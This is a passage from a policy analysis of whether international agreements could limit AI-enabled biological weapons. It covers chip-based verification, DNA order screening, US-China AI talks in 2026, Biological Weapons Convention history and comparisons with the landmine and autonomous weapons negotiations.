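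The campaign suggests that a body modelled on the IAEA run such tests, perhaps with a role for the existing network of national AI safety institutes. The Biological Weapons Convention has a secretariat of four people, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has inspectors and began listing possible misuses of AI in a March 2026 report.

If a model fails before release, the developer's government can forbid the release. If the model is already running on the company's servers, the government can order the company to withdraw it. The campaign expects national regulators to enforce these orders with licences, audits and penalties. It is much less clear what would happen if a government protected its own company or had built the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the IAEA passes apparent breaches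 to states, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. An AI agency built on the same lines would face the same five vetoes that weaken the BWC.

### Checking an agreement by counting chips

The American proposal for an AI verification system would use AI to look for weapons. Two other studies, one by Scher and Thiergart and one by Baker and colleagues, examine how governments could check one another's AI. Both start from the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually for months. These chips come through a narrow supply chain, which makes them easier to track than software.

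Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. Future chips might report their own location, which inspectors could check by timing how long the chips take to reply to servers in known places.

They would then need to know what the chips are doing. The owner would declare each job, and inspectors would rerun samples in a secure facility that both sides trusted. Power meters could help show how much work the chips had done in total. If the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of it, too little computing time would be left for a large secret training run.

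Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 900,000 chip-days of computing. If inspectors can account for 880,000, the remaining 20,000 could not support a run that needs 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 120,000 chip-days. The owner would have to hide the other 100,000 chip-days of computing somewhere else, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres.

Baker and colleagues combine such checks into six layers:

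- security features built into chips, which could record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use, combined with rerunning declared jobs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

In principle, each layer could reveal a violation even if the others failed. Baker and colleagues expect, however, that a violator could probably evade the three technical layers until much more research is done. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner, but how well these worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal they were.

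Scher and Thiergart are similarly cautious about the technology. Most of their methods need years of development, and a violator might spread training across many smaller data centres to avoid attention. They are more hopeful about politics, because inspections could often make up for missing technology if governments were willing to allow them. They think engineers could probably design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

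Neither study solves the problem of enforcement. Inspectors might also confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit without knowing whether the test is reliable or the limit keeps anyone safe. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of these evaluations as still at an early stage.

### Small biological tools and downloaded models

Counting chips would work best for a rule on the largest general-purpose models. Many biological design tools take far less computing power to train. The 20,000 unexplained chip-days in the example above would be too few to train a leading chatbot but enough to train many specialised biological models. Baker and colleagues say that their methods do not necessarily cover small models or small-scale use of large ones, and that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor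 smaller computing clusters and eventually perhaps consumer hardware.

An agreement that barred developers from training on certain data about pathogens could fail for a similar reason, even with a very large model. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify a rule covering 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it. A developer could add the forbidden data in a short extra round of training that used too little computing power for inspectors to notice.

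For open-weight models, nearly all the protection has to come before release, when the evidence of danger may be weakest. Training a large model takes many chips whether or not the developer later publishes the weights, so inspectors could detect the training run, and an agreement could require tests before publication. Once people have downloaded the model, they can run it on their own hardware and train it further to remove its safeguards. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring how people use a model by keeping its weights inside a closely watched data centre, which is impossible once copies are public. A government could order websites to take the model down, which would deter casual users, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

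Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could find small projects without counting chips, but a small project involves few people who could reveal it. Governments may have more influence over the universities that build and publish biological tools openly. They could require a risk review before publication as a condition of research funding, though this would not affect a laboratory trying to hide its work.

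### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who uses an AI model's advice to make a biological weapon must still obtain biological material. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. These suppliers can compare an order with genetic sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse the order. Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the United States adopted a policy that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it.

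Screening works the same way whether the customer used a leading chatbot, a downloaded model or no AI at all. It is also easier to verify than a limit on what a model can do, because inspectors could place harmless test orders and see whether a supplier questioned them, without access to anyone's model or data centre. A binding rule would also help careful suppliers, because their competitors could no longer save money by skipping the checks. But it would not be a red line on AI, because developers could still build and release any model.

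Screening also has gaps. Software that looks for similarities to known threats may miss a new one designed by an AI model, so it has to improve as the design tools do. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, and these machines would need built-in checks. Customer checks do little against a state that makes its own DNA or someone who obtains a dangerous organism by another route. Screening is therefore likely to be most effective against individuals and small groups that depend on commercial suppliers. Those without specialist training are also the people a capable chatbot could help most.

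## Does great-power rivalry rule out binding limits?

A limit on AI-enabled biological weapons would do little without the United States and China, because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Russia matters too, since it has a veto in the Security Council and the Soviet Union once ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Rivalry among the three makes a new treaty very hard to get, but it obstructs some kinds of limit much more than others.

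### The case against an AI treaty

James Lewis made the sceptical case in August 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. He was responding to calls for a treaty after American researchers used AI to design new viruses intended to attack only bacteria.

Lewis argues that governments need a shared sense of danger before they will limit themselves. The Cuban Missile Crisis created that sense for nuclear weapons, because leaders on both sides remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear war. AI has produced no such scare, but the Biological Weapons Convention also came about without a biological crisis. President Richard Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, largely because his advisers saw little use for it in a country with nuclear weapons, and the treaty opened for signature within three years. Rivals can evidently ban a weapon they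 don't much want, but AI is harder to limit because all three governments want it badly.

Lewis thinks shared fear is not enough to produce limits unless every side also wants to act on it. He found China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. He thinks China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. Washington and Beijing held official AI talks the next month, so he was probably too pessimistic about dialogue. He may still be right about limits, since neither government has publicly offered to accept a ceiling on its own models.

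Lewis also wants few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He would keep the subject away from the United Nations and would not let companies negotiate as the equals of states. The history of the BWC suggests that a small group can write a treaty that nearly everyone later joins, provided the two main rivals want it. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a text between themselves and then presented it to a larger disarmament conference.

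His sharpest warning is that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A ceiling on AI could work the same way if American models reached it first. The danger depends partly on what the limit covers. A cap on computing power would hold back everything a company builds, whereas a ban on giving serious help to weapon-makers would leave most of a model's abilities unrestricted. But Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials also expect talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

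Lewis points out that earlier efforts to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, since brewing equipment can also grow dangerous organisms. He recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan based on satellite images and soil samples, and that it was wrong about the factory. The United States mainly suspected chemical weapons in that case, but the same kind of mistake is possible with biological weapons. The objection that compliance is hard to verify is strong, and AI makes it stronger because a model leaves even less to photograph than a factory does.

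Lewis is less convincing on the threat. He considers biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, and says that nobody has used one except "in a salad bar and a subway car". But Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The subway attack he seems to mean, in Tokyo in 1995, used a chemical agent. The cult behind it had tried biological weapons first and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. If making the weapon is the hard part for such a group, help from an AI model matters more than he suggests.

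Lewis opposes a separate AI treaty, but not every binding rule. He thinks governments can best deal with AI's effect on weapons for now by amending existing non-proliferation agreements, and he names the BWC as one that may need a supplement. However, an amendment to the BWC would need the support of the same rivals, in a forum of nearly 190 states, which does not fit his preference for few participants. It would at least start from a prohibition that all three powers have already accepted.

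Lewis also considers two forms a successful agreement could take. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States could pledge not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. They would give up little, because the BWC already forbids them to develop any biological weapons. Lewis still thinks this unlikely, because China and Russia are preoccupied and the Trump administration prefers to talk about trade. Alternatively, negotiators could set performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for the range and payload of missiles. He doubts that anyone understands AI well enough yet to write thresholds that would last. The missile regime he uses as a model is also a voluntary political understanding among supplier countries.

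### What the three governments say

The United States objects on principle to international control of AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

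That same day, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he objects to global institutions and not to every restriction. This would leave room for a deal with China but very little for an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

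China favours international rules, at least in general terms. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account in China Military, does not specify a limit that China would accept. China has also long supported a legally binding verification protocol for the BWC. Because the United States has refused one, China has not had to act on that position, and nobody knows how it would respond to a proposal to open its laboratories.

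Russia also formally supports a binding protocol, although it blocked the agenda of the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025. It has argued that existing international law is sufficient for military AI. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin issued a joint peace declaration. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, which shows how Russia views commitments among the great powers.

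### What the Soviet Union did after it signed

The history of the BWC is the best evidence both that rivals can agree on biological weapons and that agreement may not change what they do. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did ordinary pharmaceutical research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

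In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

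The Cold War undermines the claim that rivals cannot agree, but it does not show that they will comply. The Soviet Union found the Biological Weapons Convention easy to sign partly because it had no inspectors, and rivals might sign an AI limit for the same reason if it were as easy to break. The United States destroyed its stockpile and relied on Soviet good faith.

Britain, Russia and the United States tried to repair the damage in 1992 by agreeing to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Any American negotiator will remember this, and a treaty on AI without credible inspections would be unlikely to win the US Senate's approval.

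### Keeping the weapons from terrorists

Even two governments that distrust each other have reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, since an epidemic could spread to both countries. The best evidence that Chinese and American specialists share this view is the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* (February 2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which has close ties to the Chinese government.

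The statement came out of unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. Both organisations want international cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology, joint assessment of risks that involve both AI and the life sciences, and technical safeguards on AI's biological capabilities. They call for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. They also agree that nobody should ever create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

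These are useful points of agreement, but the two organisations cannot commit their governments to anything. The statement is about non-state actors and leaves out the hardest subjects: state weapons programmes, inspections, and limits on what AI models may do. Its screening rules would follow each country's "domestic laws and practices". That supports parallel national laws, which rivals could adopt without trusting each other much, more than it supports a treaty with inspectors.

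American and Chinese experts in another unofficial dialogue, on AI and national security, also share a concern about biological and cyber risks. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, discusses this concern in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more doubtful about official talks on misuse. It argues that mutual distrust over COVID-19 and over China's use of AI against dissidents complicates them. It considers military AI an easier subject because both armed forces want to avoid accidents and unintended escalation. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

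The United States and China distrust each other over COVID-19. The White House website presents a leak from a Chinese laboratory as the true origin of the pandemic, and China rejects this. A proposal for American inspectors in Chinese virus laboratories would immediately reopen the dispute. But neither a rule that DNA suppliers must check their customers nor a joint warning about a dangerous model would require the two countries to agree on where the pandemic began. The objection is therefore strongest against inspections, which would also distinguish an enforceable treaty from a promise.

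CNAS also acknowledges that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, citing a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. It thinks this record calls for vigilance but does not make talks pointless.

### How rivalry could create the danger

Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at NTI, argues that rivalry itself could make biological weapons more attractive. His essay, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, appeared during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 and draws on the security dilemma. One country takes a step to protect itself, and a rival sees a threat and responds, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Both can end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

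Paxton notes that biological weapons are not obviously useful to a state, since they are slow and unpredictable. Whether a government wants them depends on its wider strategy, including its judgement of what its rivals are doing. That judgement is unreliable because so much of biology is dual-use. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about their rivals and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

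He then applies this to AI. American politicians and executives say that the United States must keep its lead and keep China from sharing in the gains, while prominent people warn that the same technology might end humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both messages could conclude that Washington wants sole control of something extremely dangerous, whatever reassurances it offers. They might then revise their view of American intentions on biological weapons and start to prepare for such weapons.

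Paxton warns of what could happen but does not show that China has changed its view. The Soviet case makes that warning more plausible. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon had ended the American programme. They used the supposed American weapons to justify their own.

If Paxton is right, rivalry is a reason to seek limits as well as an obstacle to them. But a limit nobody can check would not end the suspicion he describes, because each side would assume the other was cheating. Regular contact between officials and scientists might do more to reduce it in the short term, and need not wait for a treaty.

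### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments held three summits in 2026 that touched on AI. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow reports. The first took place in September during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they formally established an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

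*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' brief statements on their AI dialogue, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. Neither statement mentions biology or limits what either country may build.

The incident channel could in principle carry a warning about a biological threat, since nothing in the text excludes one. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. These questions were still unresolved on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would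 follow an alert.

After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but no such agreement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement Bessent described does not cover biological weapons, and a scientist who used AI to design one would satisfy it because a human would be involved.

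None of these understandings creates a legal obligation to limit AI, but they show that the two governments can discuss its risks while competing, which Lewis doubted in August. An incident channel might also help in an outbreak, when each side would want to know quickly whether the other suspected an attack. So far, though, Washington and Beijing have agreed only to talk, partly through trade officials, who are unlikely to design a system of biological inspections.

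### The autonomous weapons talks

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, have gone on much longer. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026, when participants decided to spend two more years working on a possible agreement. BNN Bloomberg's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted that year.

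Most countries at the UN talks on AI "killer robots" supported work towards a treaty. Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on one, but campaigners accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026) also identifies Russia as the main obstacle in the final days. Frederico Meyer, who was Brazil's ambassador at the talks and also chairs the Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

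AI-enabled biological weapons should be easier to limit than autonomous weapons in one respect, because the great powers would give up much less by pledging not to use AI to make them. Armies already use AI-guided drones in Ukraine and would lose something valuable under a treaty banning autonomous weapons, whereas the BWC outlawed biological weapons half a century ago and no government openly wants them back.

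A ceiling on model capabilities, by contrast, would restrict AI systems that governments want for medicine, industry and defence, and inspectors would need access to some of their most closely guarded technology. The great powers' reluctance in the autonomous weapons talks is a better guide to how they would receive such a ceiling. Those talks, like the BWC, work by consensus, so majority support for a treaty was not enough to start negotiating one.

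### Treaties without the great powers

A majority can leave a consensus forum and write its own treaty. Campaigners and middle-sized countries did this with anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, after UN-backed negotiations produced only weak restrictions. Canada invited willing governments to a separate process. They finished the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 after less than a year of formal negotiation, but China, Russia and the United States never joined.

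The treaty still achieved a great deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost ended. The stigma also discouraged some non-members from using these mines, including the United States, which largely stopped for decades. But Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A ban that the great powers haven't joined evidently weakens when its members feel threatened by one of them.

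Landmines also suited this approach better than AI does. Dozens of countries made or used them, so the treaty's members could remove much of the problem by changing their own behaviour. Very few countries can train a leading AI model. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, may be the closer comparison. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it or given up its weapons because of it.

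Members of an AI treaty would have some influence over American and Chinese companies because they could control access to their own markets. They could bar a model from their territory until it passed a test for whether it provides dangerous help with biology, much as the European Union can restrict models that break its AI Act. If enough large economies joined, companies might apply the same safeguards everywhere to avoid maintaining separate versions. Members could also require DNA suppliers on their territory to screen orders.

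Market pressure would not affect a defence ministry's own models and would have little effect on open-weight ones. This is a serious gap because China is using open models to win support abroad (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

The chip supply chain gives some middle-sized countries a second source of influence. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and parts. These governments could in theory allow sales only to countries that accept inspections. However, all three depend on the United States for their defence and would be very reluctant to threaten it with a cutoff.

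The great powers might also join later. China and France did not join the BWC until 1984, nine years after it took effect. If willing countries started an AI treaty now, the great powers could later join one with tested rules and trained inspectors, which is more than the Global Dialogue or the US-China talks now offer. But the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to the BWC from the beginning, and an AI treaty that started without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers until those two countries joined.
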